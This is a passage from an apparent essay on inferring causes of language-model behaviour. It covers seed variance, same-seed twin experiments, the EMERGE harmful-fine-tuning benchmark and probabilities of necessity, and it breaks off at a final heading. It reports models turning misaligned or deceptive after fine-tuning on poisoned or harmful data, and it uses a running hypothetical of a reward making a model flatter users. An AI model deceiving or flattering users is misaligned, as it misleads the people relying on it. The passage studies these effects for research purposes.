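Both models need the same sampling settings because many of these behaviours are rare. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When they asked the model how to make quick money in the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned. They drew tokens at random, and if they had always taken the most probable token, that rate would probably have been zero. A team that samples at random from one model and takes the most probable tokens from the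 other can therefore mistake a difference in settings for a difference in training.

The grader is usually another language model, which scores each reply from 0 to 100. Replies below a cut-off, often 30, count as misaligned. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one set of replies with different graders and different rules for scores exactly on the cut-off. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, and none of this variation came from the model being tested. Rates from two studies with different graders may therefore not be comparable.

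When the same grader scores every model, comparisons between models can be much more stable than the rates it produces. Domingues and colleagues tried fifteen combinations of cut-offs for misalignment and coherence. Their ranking of eight models, from most to least affected by harmful fine-tuning, hardly changed, and no model moved more than one place. But a fixed grader can still mislead if it responds to something else that the training changed. For example, a grader lenient towards friendly replies would miss some of a warmer model's errors and make the warmth reward look safer than it is.

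Discarding incoherent replies, as graders often do, can cause a similar problem, because fine-tuning may make a model less coherent. In one of the eight models, Qwen3-8B, harmful fine-tuning reduced the share of coherent replies by 26.5 percentage points on average. The two models being compared were therefore scored on somewhat different questions, although they took the same test. When Domingues and colleagues recalculated their results using only the questions that had scores for both models in each comparison, the pattern remained the same.

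### Matched controls on a larger scale

EMERGE, a benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, pairs thirteen harmful fine-tuning sets with controls. The harmful sets include wrong advice about cars, careers and the law, false answers in mathematics, and insecure code. For twelve of them, the control has the same prompts with good answers, so the harmful and control models train on the same subjects and in the same format. The control is like the placebo in a drug trial. For insecure code, the control is the secure code set, which shares the subject and the format but very few of the prompts.

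The researchers trained each of the eight models separately on each of the thirteen harmful sets and thirteen controls, producing 104 harmful and 104 control *adapters*, which are small sets of additional weights that change a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. They then measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, on 3,202 test items. For each model, they left out items on the subject of its fine-tuning data, because they would expect a model trained on bad legal advice to give it.

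If *r* is the rate of some misbehaviour before fine-tuning and *r′* the rate afterwards, the benchmark's measure of the shift is

Δ = (*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

This is the increase as a share of the largest possible increase. A rise from 0% to 15% gives 0.15, while a rise from 70% to 85% gives 0.5. A negative value means the model improved.

The mean shift was 0.233 for the harmful adapters and −0.023 for the controls. Both groups faced the same test prompts, which the researchers chose because they invite bad behaviour, and the controls hardly changed, so the prompts alone don't explain the harmful models' answers. The harmful adapters also lost an average of 1.4 points on capability tests, while the controls gained 0.1. A loss of capability can look like bad behaviour, since a model that has forgotten a fact may appear to be lying, but this difference seems too small to explain the gap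 in mean shift.

The choice of comparison model also affects these results. The harmful adapters' shift in deception was 0.429 relative to the original models and 0.543 relative to the controls. The second figure is larger because the controls were trained on good answers, which made them less deceptive, with a shift of −0.114. Good answers are the opposite of harmful ones, like the corrective replies in the company's example, so the comparison with the controls combines the harm from the harmful answers with the benefit from the good ones.

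Ministral-3-14B, a control trained on secure code, shifted by 0.275, more than the average harmful adapter, while no other control shifted by more than 0.090. The researchers note that secure code is the only control set with different prompts, and that training on code in general may explain part of the shift. The mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because seven other models trained on the same secure code showed no comparable shift. Ministral also shifted the most under harmful fine-tuning, by 0.565 on average, so it may be unusually easy to disturb.

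Chance is another possibility, because the researchers ran each combination of model and data set only once. It's also unclear whether the paired models shared a seed, because their paper contradicts itself on this. These problems matter little for an average over 104 pairs, but a large gap in any single pair may partly reflect ordinary variation between runs.

### Rewriting part of pretraining

Nadkarni and colleagues' method brings the comparison model even closer to the original. They start from a saved checkpoint, edit some of the data that came next, and repeat only that part of pretraining. They used two sizes of OLMo 2, an earlier generation of the Olmo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The procedure has four steps:

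1. **Choose test items.** The researchers selected facts that the model had just learned, meaning that it answered correctly at one checkpoint for the first time and kept answering correctly at later ones.
2. **Match documents to the items.** They searched the data from just before that checkpoint for documents that might have taught the facts. For "The capital city of France is Paris", these were documents that mention both Paris and France.
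3. **Edit the documents.** They replaced the matching documents with unrelated ones from the next part of the training data. Over 96% of the replacements had exactly as many tokens as the originals.
4. **Retrain from the checkpoint.** They continued training for 500 steps with the smaller model and 150 with the larger. The learning rate and the order of all other documents stayed the same.

The result is close to a same-seed twin, but training on the same data from the same checkpoint gave a slightly different model each time. The researchers attribute this variation to dividing the work among many processors. They therefore repeated the training several times on both the edited and the original data.

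Repeating the original training also matters because the researchers chose only test items that the original checkpoint answered correctly, including some that it got right partly by luck. The table gives accuracy for multiple-choice questions. The researchers searched for documents relevant to each question with two methods, one that compares keywords and one that compares embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. They then replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents for each question.

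| Model | Question set | Original data again | Keyword matches replaced | Embedding matches replaced | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 26.9% |
| 1 billion | OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 27.6% |
| 1 billion | SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
| 7 billion | MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 26.9% |
| 7 billion | OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 27.6% |
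| 7 billion | SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

When the larger model was retrained on the original data, its accuracy on the OpenBookQA items was 78.0%. Replacing the keyword matches reduced it to 65.3%, a drop of about 13 points. Comparing that result with the original checkpoint's 100% would overstate the edit's effect as almost 35 points, because retraining without the edit also lowers accuracy by about 22 points.

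For simple facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, replacing the documents that mention both terms reduced accuracy, although these were at most 4.7% of the documents. Moving such documents earlier in training led the model to learn some facts sooner. Results were similar whether the replacements were unrelated documents or documents that express the same type of relation between other pairs of terms. This suggests that accuracy depended on training with the particular pair, rather than with sentences about capitals in general.

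But the models still learned many of the facts. After the researchers replaced every document that mentioned both terms, accuracy remained 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentioned *either* term, the models no longer learned the facts. This larger edit affected between 17% and 44% of the documents, but accuracy on other facts hardly changed. This suggests that the edit did not damage the models generally, and that documents mentioning only one of the terms had contributed to the learning. A model might, for instance, combine information from several documents, none of which states the fact.

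The search methods also selected many documents of little use. Nadkarni and colleagues used GPT-5 to assess whether the best matches contained enough information to answer the question. By this measure, between 10% and 61% of them did, depending on the question set and the search method. The embedding method found fewer useful documents than the keyword method, and replacing its matches reduced accuracy less. If a behaviour persists after every document found by a search is removed, the training data may still be responsible, because the search may have missed the documents that mattered.

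## How much would the behaviour have varied without the change?

Two runs of the same recipe rarely produce the same model, so a control can match the changed model in its data, settings, prompts and grader and still behave differently. If the company trains one model with the warmth reward and one without it, the difference between them combines the effect of the reward with the effect of the random seeds, and that single comparison can't show how much is due to each. The company also has to find out how much two models would differ if it changed only the seed.

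### Why two runs on the same data differ

Training adjusts the weights in thousands of small steps, and each step depends on the current weights, so a slight difference early on changes the steps that follow. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, so two runs that diverge may not end up with the same weights.

Even a tiny difference at the start of training can lead to a different model. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained an image classifier twice with the same random choices, but changed one initial weight in the second copy by the smallest amount the computer could represent (for example, from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313). After three passes through the data, one copy had an accuracy of 41% and the other 31%, though both ended at about 90%. When they repeated this with other weights,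 the final models varied about as much as models with entirely different initial weights. Models that differed only in their initial weights had similar accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points, but two such models disagreed on nearly 11% of the test images.

Hardware alone can make training runs differ. Some fast numerical libraries don't repeat their arithmetic exactly, and Summers and Dinneen found that this alone made accuracy vary about as much as new initial weights did. A company that has kept its seed may be unable to recreate its model unless it also forces the library to repeat its arithmetic exactly, which reduced speed by about 15% in their tests.

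The effect of a small difference also depends on when in training it is introduced. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a partly trained network, slightly disturbed one copy's weights, and trained both copies with identical random choices. They then blended the two final models' weights in different proportions. If the blends fit the data worse than the two final models do, there is a *loss barrier* between them, which suggests that training found two different solutions. At the start of training, disturbing a single weight was enough to create a barrier. The same disturbances had much less effect after only 0.5% of training, and by halfway only very large disturbances had an effect. Fine-tuning was generally more stable because it starts from trained weights, although longer pretraining made it less stable in some language models.

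These results limit what a team can learn from a single same-seed twin, because an early change can send the run to a different solution regardless of the change's content, much as a new seed would. The team therefore needs several pairs of twins, with a different seed for each pair, to distinguish the effect of the content from the effect of disturbing the run.

Training runs for large language models can also go badly wrong. Van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers among their fifty pretraining runs, both among the ten models they trained at the largest size, 410 million parameters. In both runs, the training loss, a measure of prediction error, spiked repeatedly. If a fifth of all runs at that size go wrong, a comparison of one changed model with one control has a 32% chance of including exactly one bad run, and the team might attribute the resulting difference to the change. The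 one-fifth figure is rough because it comes from only ten runs.

Some of the spread between runs on a fixed test comes from the choice of questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates how much runs differ over the whole population from which a test set is drawn. For fully trained networks, this variance was about twenty times smaller than the variance on the test set, so most of the apparent differences in quality came from the choice of questions. Networks trained for much less time had larger real differences. In the company's case, seeds might only affect *which* false claims a model accepts. The acceptance rate on 1,000 prompts could then have a standard deviation across seeds of up to about one percentage point, even if every model accepted 10% of all such claims.

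### Three seeds and a 35-billion-parameter model

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. They spent weeks trying to raise accuracy with better data and different training schedules, and interpreted the small differences between the resulting models. Then they trained one version of a 35-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the seed.

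| Seed | Accuracy score | Logic score | Answers not in the requested form | Median length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 132 words |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 148 words |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 152 words |

The accuracy scores have a range of 7.7 points and an estimated standard deviation of 4.4. The largest effect the researchers had measured for any change to the data or recipe was 6.9 points. That effect is better compared with the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs, which is 4.4 × √2, or 6.2 points. A gap of 6.9 points between one changed run and one control would therefore be unremarkable even if the change did nothing.

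Other measures were much steadier. All three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, while the original model had not done so on any of 1,000 questions. Median reasoning length fell from about 1,010 words to around 150, a drop far larger than the 20-word spread between seeds. One run would have been enough to detect either change. But behavioural measures aren't always steadier than accuracy. The share of answers in the wrong form ranged from 3% to 41%, so a team has to measure the spread for the behaviour it is studying.

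Three runs give only a vague estimate of the spread. If scores follow a bell curve with true standard deviation σ, and *n* runs have an estimated standard deviation *s*, then (*n* − 1)*s*²/σ² follows a known distribution, called chi-square with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs, 95% of that distribution lies between 0.0506 and 7.38. Since 2 × 4.4² = 38.7, the limits for σ are

√(38.7 / 7.38) = 2.3 and √(38.7 / 0.0506) = 27.7.

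More runs would narrow the interval quickly. The table assumes that the estimate remains 4.4.

| Runs | 95% interval for the standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 to 27.7 |
| 5 | 2.6 to 12.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 to 8.0 |
| 30 | 3.5 to 5.9 |

The spread determines how many runs a comparison needs. To detect a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level with a probability of 90%, each group needs about

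*n* = 2 × (3.24 × σ / Δ)²

runs, where 3.24 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 1.28 for the probability of detection. With σ = 4.4, Kirouane and Petrocheilos would need 11 runs per group for an effect of 6.3 points and 40 for an effect of 3.2 points, which they couldn't afford. But σ might be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7, so the true requirement for the larger effect could be anything from 3 runs per group to about 400.

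One of their accuracy effects did appear larger than chance variation. During the project they trained fifteen versions of the model, six on reasoning examples alone and nine with a second phase that added ordinary conversations. The first group averaged 73.6 and the second 66.7. Randomly assigning the fifteen scores to the two groups would produce a gap this large about 0.08% of the time. But the versions also differed in their reasoning data, like the past runs in the company's records. Comparing only models with the same version of the data left so few possible assignments that the *p*-value rose to 0.125. The second phase probably reduces accuracy, but a planned experiment would be much better evidence.

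Five runs can be enough when an effect is large. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to strengthen, weaken or reverse its preference for one sentence pattern over another. The preference score rose by between 0.66 and 0.84 in all five seeds with strengthening data, compared with a change of between −0.02 and 0.06 with control data.

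### When runs either work or fail

These formulas assume a bell curve, which may be wrong for the Greek model. Two of its three scores are almost equal and the third is much lower, so the recipe may usually work and occasionally fail.

In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) used each of 36 training recipes to train 59 models to detect false answers. With one recipe, most models scored about 0.97, but about a fifth fell below the required level and several were near chance. Almost no model scored near the average, which lay between the two groups. Developers rarely publish the results needed to notice such a split. Of the 300 published descriptions of fine-tuned models that Choi and colleagues surveyed, only three gave results from more than one run.

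In such cases, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) recommends measuring the probability that a run succeeds separately from how well the successful runs perform. A training change might affect only the probability. Suppose a reward raises the share of runs that produce a flattering model from 10% to 30%. If a team trains one model with the reward and one without, there is a 27% chance that only the model trained with the reward flatters, a 7% chance that only the other does, and a 66% chance that the two come out alike, even though the reward tripled the probability of flattery.

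Ruling out a rare failure takes many runs. If 5% of runs fail, the probability of no failures in 59 runs is 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or just under 5%. A team therefore needs 59 runs without a failure to say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

### An experiment with same-seed twins

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured how a single training example affects a model. They trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, using eight seeds and four conditions for each seed. The models started from random weights and trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text. Each run had 9,536 steps of 256 rows of text.

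In three of the conditions, the researchers replaced one row of the batch at step 200 with a row containing a 194-token passage. One passage was about Jimmie Nicol, a real drummer who briefly stood in for Ringo Starr and whose full name appears four times in the training data. Another was about Gizmo Harrington, an invented pianist who supposedly recorded with the Beatles. The third consisted of random characters. In the fourth condition, the twin, they left the batch unchanged. They chose the drummer and pianist passages so that each would change the batch's gradient, the calculated direction for adjusting the weights, by nearly the same amount, with a difference of 0.14%.

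For each seed, all four models were bit-for-bit identical at step 199 and training was deterministic from then on, so any later difference between them must come from the replaced row. This is the closest any pretraining experiment has come to Lewis's small miracle.

The researchers tested whether a model had learned its passage by comparing its predictions of those tokens with the predictions of the same-seed model trained on the other passage. They measured the difference in *nats*. An advantage of 0.04 nats means the model gave each token about 4% more probability on average.

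| Passage | Advantage 50 steps later | Advantage at the end | Minimum detectable effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented pianist | 0.039 | 0.010 (*p* = 0.25) | 0.025 |
| Real drummer | 0.044 | −0.009 (*p* = 0.71) | 0.079 |

Fifty steps after the row entered training, the models that had seen a passage predicted it better than those that had not, at all eight seeds and for both passages. At the end of training, the researchers detected no advantage for either passage. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect the experiment would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. With eight pairs, it is about 1.16 times the standard deviation of the differences within pairs.

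The final result for the pianist passage is more informative than the one for the drummer passage. The experiment would very probably have detected the pianist passage's advantage if it had stayed at 0.039, so that advantage almost certainly shrank. The experiment had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an advantage of 0.044 for the drummer passage, so the drummer result is compatible with both complete forgetting and no forgetting.

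The researchers compared the two passages with each other because a comparison with the twin alone could have made a general drift look like an effect of the passage. The replacement changed the entire row of 1,024 tokens, so a changed model's training data differed from its twin's by much more than the passage. At the end of training, changed models differed from their twins by 0.052 nats even on a passage they had never seen, and the difference was in the same direction at all eight seeds.

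The researchers also added the passage measure after seeing their other results. Their main planned test compared the drummer and pianist passages on the loss barrier between each final model and its twin. The difference was 0.007, below the minimum detectable effect of 0.032. The barriers averaged 0.15, compared with 4.9 between models with different seeds. By this measure, the changed models stayed close to their twins in function, although their weights had moved 44% as far apart as those of models with different seeds. The random characters moved the weights about as far as the readable passages did.

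### The date of the measurement

"The pianist row made the model better at predicting the passage" is true of the models at step 249 but probably false, or nearly so, of the finished models at step 9,536. A row can improve a model's predictions at one step without improving them at another, so a causal claim about training should be tied to a specific training step or checkpoint.

A company could get two correct but different answers about the effect of a reward, depending on when it tests. Suppose the reward raises a model's agreement with false claims from 4% to 13%, and later training on honest answers leaves both that model and the control at 4%. A test just after the reward stage would show a large effect, while a test of the released model would show none. An engineer tracing the source of a behaviour during development needs the earlier test, but a user has more reason to care about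 the later one.

Effects can also grow after the change. When Speck and Shepard compared training loss between changed runs and their twins, the typical gap was under 0.0001 ten steps after the replacement, rose to about 0.01 after a hundred, and then declined slowly. Unlike the passage effect, the distance between the weights grew, from tiny at step 249 to nearly its final size by the middle of training. A team that tests only one checkpoint could miss an effect that has faded or has yet to appear.

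### Which runs does the probability describe?

A seeded run has only one possible outcome, so the released model's chance of passing the 10% line could only be 0 or 1, with or without the reward. The counts of nine in ten and three in ten are proportions of the runs the company chose to include, not probabilities for the released model.

The choice can reverse the result. Suppose the order of the fine-tuning data matters, and half of the possible orders are type A and half are type B. The table shows invented proportions of runs that produce a flattering model under some other reward.

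| Data order | Without the reward | With the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 20% | 70% |
| Type B | 40% | 30% |
| Both, equally often | 30% | 50% |

If a team varies the initial weights but always uses its default order, which happens to be of type B, it will find that the reward makes flattery less likely, whereas a team that varies both will find that the reward makes flattery more likely. Both findings are correct for the runs each team studied. A critic might conclude that whether a reward raises the probability of a behaviour depends on the analyst's choices, and so can't be what makes the reward a cause.

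This objection shows that the probability depends on which set of runs is considered. A drug's average effect likewise depends on which patients are in the trial, but it is still a fact about those patients. The analyst chooses which runs to consider, but the training procedure determines the probability across them. Choi and colleagues make that choice explicit by defining a recipe to include a *randomness policy*, which states what varies between runs. In their experiments, the initial values of new weights, the order of the examples and the choice of examples all vary.

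Some choices of what to vary are more reasonable than others, depending on the question. A company that wants to know what its next release will be like should vary whatever will vary in practice, perhaps the fine-tuning seed but not the base model. A researcher making a claim about warmth rewards in general should vary the base model and the data too. Neither should choose what to vary after seeing which choice gives the answer they prefer.

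Which seeds are used probably matters little. A small change in how hard someone spins a roulette wheel changes the number that comes up, so almost any natural mix of spins gives the same proportion of reds. Training is similarly sensitive, so two long lists of seeds chosen without looking at the results should give similar proportions. Some evidence suggests that the kind of randomness varied doesn't matter much either. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the loss of a 300-million-parameter language model had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both varied, based on five runs in each case. But these figures describe the spread of one recipe and don't show that the *effect* of a training change is the same under each kind of variation.

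Many developers never vary the seed. In the random sample of 200 models that Choi and colleagues surveyed, 110 descriptions listed a fixed seed, and 92 of those used 42. If a developer repeats such a run exactly, the proportion of runs with other seeds that show the behaviour is irrelevant. But if the developer changes the data or the hardware, the new run with seed 42 may diverge from the old one as much as a run with a different seed would, so that proportion becomes relevant again.

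The general claim that a reward raises the probability of flattery therefore still holds, as long as it specifies a set of runs. This is less helpful for the singular claim about the released model, because in a single seeded run the reward can raise the chance of the behaviour only from 0 to 1, which is the but-for condition again. How much we can infer about that model from the proportions over other runs depends partly on whether runs with the same seed tend to respond alike.

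### Behaviours chosen because they moved

People usually investigate a behaviour because they have noticed a change in it. The behaviours that happen to change the most attract attention, so chance differences look like effects of the training change.

Suppose the company trains two models with the warmth reward and different seeds. As before, seeds contribute a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points, so the gap between two models has a standard deviation of about 4 points. An analyst who accounts only for prompt sampling would calculate a standard error of 1.5 points and call any gap over 3 points significant. About 45% of such pairs would have a gap that large, even though the two models differ only in their seeds.

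If the company measures twenty independent behaviours with the same spread, the largest increase will average about 7.4 points by chance alone. A report on that behaviour would look impressive, but the expected difference with fresh seeds is zero.

Choosing individual prompts is just as risky. Suppose two models trained with the same recipe each agree with 10% of the 1,000 false claims, and their agreement with each other is 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, as van der Wal and colleagues found for multiple-choice answers. Each model would then accept about 45 false claims that the other rejects. Someone who looked only for new cases of flattery could collect about 45 examples without any change in training.

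*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with seed 42 seemed to improve as its fine-tuning set grew to 2,600 examples. Its error score fell from 0.049 to 0.035, a difference of fourteen test items, and one of the steps between data sizes was statistically significant. The researchers then retrained the model at all four data sizes with three new seeds. The average scores lay between 0.0397 and 0.0407, a difference of one test item, and the best size varied with the seed. The original significance test had accounted for variation in the choice of test items but not in the choice of seed.

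The same caution applies to the Ministral model trained on secure code, which drew attention because it shifted far more than any other control. Domingues and colleagues note that their error bars don't include the full variation between runs. Repeating the training would probably give a smaller shift, even if Ministral really does shift more easily than the other models.

A team can avoid most of this bias by using the original observation only to choose what to study. It then chooses the behaviour, prompts and cut-off before training new models with new seeds, and leaves the original pair out of the estimate. If the company's released model prompted the investigation, its 13% should not be included in the results for the reward group. Including it would raise the count from nine in ten to ten in eleven by adding a model already known to show the behaviour.

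## Can an average effect show what caused this model's behaviour?

Suppose the company repeats its experiment with thousands of seeds and again finds the behaviour in 90% of the models trained with the warmth reward and 30% of those trained without it. Chance can't explain a gap of that size, but the company still can't say whether its released model would have shown the behaviour without the reward.

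More runs of this kind won't show whether the reward caused this model's behaviour. Each run shows what a seed does either with the reward or without it, and the claim about this model concerns both. Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, notes that if a cause and an effect can each only be present or absent, a case can respond in just four ways. A seed might produce the behaviour both with and without the reward, only with it, only without it, or never. The released model was trained with the reward and shows the behaviour, so its seed produces the behaviour either regardless of the reward or only with it, and the group percentages don't show which.

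### Necessity and sufficiency

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define three probabilities for questions of this kind.

| Probability | Question about the warmth reward |
|---|---|
| Necessity (PN) | A model had the reward and shows the behaviour. How probable is it that it would not have shown the behaviour without the reward? |
| Sufficiency (PS) | A model had no reward and doesn't show the behaviour. How probable is it that it would have shown the behaviour with the reward? |
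| Necessity and sufficiency (PNS) | How probable is it that a seed produces the behaviour with the reward and not without it? |

An auditor asking about the released model needs the probability of necessity. A team considering adding the reward to a well-behaved model should be more interested in the probability of sufficiency.

Let p<sub>1</sub> be the probability of the behaviour with the reward and p<sub>0</sub> the probability without it. The shares of the four kinds of seed, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, are unknown, but they must add up to the known totals.

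| | Behaviour without the reward | No behaviour without the reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour with the reward | *a* | *b* | p<sub>1</sub> |
| No behaviour with the reward | *c* | *d* | 1 − p<sub>1</sub> |
| Total | p<sub>0</sub> | 1 − p<sub>0</sub> | 1 |

The probability of necessity is *b*/p<sub>1</sub>, the share of flattering models in the reward group that needed the reward. Since *a* can't be larger than p<sub>0</sub>, *b* must be at least p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>. And since *b* and *d* add up to 1 − p<sub>0</sub>, *b* can't be larger than that. Dividing by p<sub>1</sub> gives

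max(0, (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)/p<sub>1</sub>) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p<sub>0</sub>)/p<sub>1</sub>).

Tian and Pearl proved that nobody can narrow these bounds without further data or assumptions. For the warmth reward, the bounds are 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. The reward was therefore probably necessary for the released model's behaviour, but the probability that it wasn't is at least 22%. PNS is between 0.6 and 0.7, and the probability of sufficiency is between 0.86 and 1.

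The uncertainty is easier to see with whole training runs. Suppose the company trains a model from each of ten seeds twice, once with the reward and once without it, and reports only that nine models with the reward and three without it show the behaviour. Two sets of results fit those totals.

| Seeds that produce the behaviour | If the reward never prevents it | If the reward prevents it once |
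|---|---|---|
| With or without the reward | 3 | 2 |
| Only with the reward | 6 | 7 |
| Only without the reward | 0 | 1 |
| Not at all | 1 | 0 |

The reward was necessary for either six or seven of the nine flattering models, which gives the same bounds of 0.67 and 0.78.

With a weaker effect, the bounds can be very wide. If p<sub>1</sub> is 0.3 and p<sub>0</sub> is 0.2, the bounds are 0.33 and 1. Out of ten seeds, two might produce the behaviour with or without the reward and one only with it, or three might produce it only with the reward and two only without it. The average effect is ten percentage points in both cases, but the reward was necessary for one of the three flattering models trained with it in the first case and for all three in the second.

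The bounds apply only if the reward was assigned independently of how the seeds would respond, as in a randomised experiment, and if the released model is a typical member of the reward group. They also require p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>0</sub> to be known, but with only ten runs per group, the 95% interval is about 0.55 to nearly 1 for p<sub>1</sub> and about 0.07 to 0.65 for p<sub>0</sub>. The range from 0.67 to 0.78 therefore greatly understates the uncertainty left by the company's original twenty runs.

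### Assuming that the reward never prevents the behaviour

Statisticians often replace the bounds with a single number by assuming *monotonicity*, which here means that no seed produces the behaviour only without the reward. Then *c* is zero, *a* equals p<sub>0</sub>, and the probability of necessity equals the lower bound, (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)/p<sub>1</sub>. The assumption makes little difference in the strong example, where it gives 0.67, but in the weak example it reduces a range of 0.33 to 1 to the single value 0.33.

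Monotonicity is much less obviously true of training than of a poison that never does anyone any good. In the invented example with two types of data order, a reward raises the probability of flattery from 20% to 70% with type A orders and lowers it from 40% to 30% with type B orders. The reward must therefore prevent flattery in at least a tenth of type B runs, which violates monotonicity. Across both types, the probability rises from 30% to 50%, so someone who assumed monotonicity would put the probability of necessity at 0.4.

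Dawid and Musio describe a method for using additional information about cases, which gives a lower bound of 0.5 for the true figure. The lower bound is 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 for type A runs and 0 for type B runs. Seven in ten of the flattering models trained with this reward had type A orders, so the lower bound for a flattering model whose order is unknown is 0.7 × 0.71 = 0.5. If the company knows its model had a type A order, it can use 0.71 instead.

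For a given average effect, the more seeds in which the reward prevents flattery, the higher the probability of necessity. Each of those seeds must be offset by another in which the reward produces flattery, or the average effect would be smaller.

Kwok and colleagues found that training is sensitive to small changes early on, which is another reason to doubt monotonicity. Suppose adding the reward changes the probability of the behaviour and also completely re-randomises the outcome, as a new seed would. A seed's outcome with the reward then gives no information about its outcome without it, so the probability of necessity is 1 − p<sub>0</sub>, which is 0.7 in the strong example and 0.8 in the weak one.

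The same reasoning applies to changes with no average effect. Suppose a developer moves one comma in the early training data, and 30% of models flatter users with or without the move. If the move randomly redraws each model's outcome, 70% of the models that flatter users would not have done so if the comma had stayed put. The comma passes the but-for test for those models, although its position doesn't help explain flattery. To show that warmth mattered, and not just that something changed, the company also needs the average effect.

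*Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) develops precise estimators that rely on either monotonicity or conditional independence, and acknowledges that both assumptions may fail in practice. Paired seeds can partly test monotonicity. If the pairing holds the randomness fixed, a single seed that produces the behaviour only without the reward refutes monotonicity. Confirming it is harder, because ruling out rare exceptions takes dozens of pairs.

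### Using records of ordinary practice

Combining an experiment with records of what people chose for themselves can reveal more about a single case. Tian and Pearl invented a lawsuit over the death of Mr. A, who had taken a drug voluntarily. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 died without it. The trial alone gives a lower bound of only 0.125 for the probability of necessity. Among people who chose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users died.

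At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of the 2,000 people outside the trial would have died if nobody had taken it. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths. So neither of the two users who died would have died without the drug, and the probability of necessity for Mr. A is 1, apart from sampling error. In this example, patients who were going to die anyway had avoided the drug.

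A company's records of past runs could help in the same way if its engineers had tended to avoid the reward in runs that would have produced flattering models anyway. But the recorded runs would have to come from the same population as the experimental runs, so the two sets of data couldn't be combined if the company had changed its base model in between.

### The dispute over relative risk

Courts have long had to draw conclusions about individuals from group data. The *relative risk* is p<sub>1</sub>/p<sub>0</sub>, and the lower bound on the probability of necessity is 1 − 1/(relative risk), so this probability is above one half whenever the relative risk is above 2. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* includes *Cook v. United States* (1982), which concerned people who developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination.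 The court held that a relative risk above 2 made the vaccine more likely than not to be responsible in a given case.

A relative risk below 2 doesn't by itself settle whether causation is more likely than not. With a relative risk of 1.5, for example, the probability of necessity is at least 0.33, so it could still be 0.9. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smokers with lung cancer, reaches the same conclusion.

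In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, Greenland and Robins (1988) distinguish *excess cases*, which would not have occurred by a given date without the exposure, from *etiologic cases*, in which the exposure contributed to the disease. An exposure that makes a disease occur earlier can contribute to many cases that would have occurred by that date anyway.

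They give the example of soldiers exposed to radiation in a nuclear weapons test, 24 of whom develop leukaemia within 20 years. Without the radiation, 18 would have. The radiation may have caused mutations in six soldiers and done nothing to the other 18, or it may have brought every case forward by five years, so that six cases fell within the 20 years instead of after them. The excess fraction is 6/24, or 0.25, either way, but the etiologic fraction is 0.25 under the first explanation and 1 under the second. Even a perfect comparison group would show only the six excess cases, so choosing between the explanations requires biological knowledge.

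Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, wrote that experts very often treat the fraction estimated from group data as the probability of causation, and that the error had entered judicial precedents and legislation. Schachtman Law defends the doubling rule. It accepts that such objections could be correct but says the person making the claim has to prove it. If there is serious evidence that a subgroup responds differently, researchers can study that subgroup and calculate its relative risk.

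That is a reasonable way to decide who should lose a lawsuit when the evidence is inconclusive, but it doesn't make 0.25 the probability that radiation contributed to a soldier's leukaemia. The same problem arises in training. If all models drift towards flattery during reinforcement learning, the warmth reward might only make them cross the 10% line sooner, and comparing finished models would reveal only the excess cases. A developer can find the cases the reward only sped up more easily than an epidemiologist could, because it can save checkpoints from runs with and without the reward and see when each crossed the line.

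### Dawid's objection

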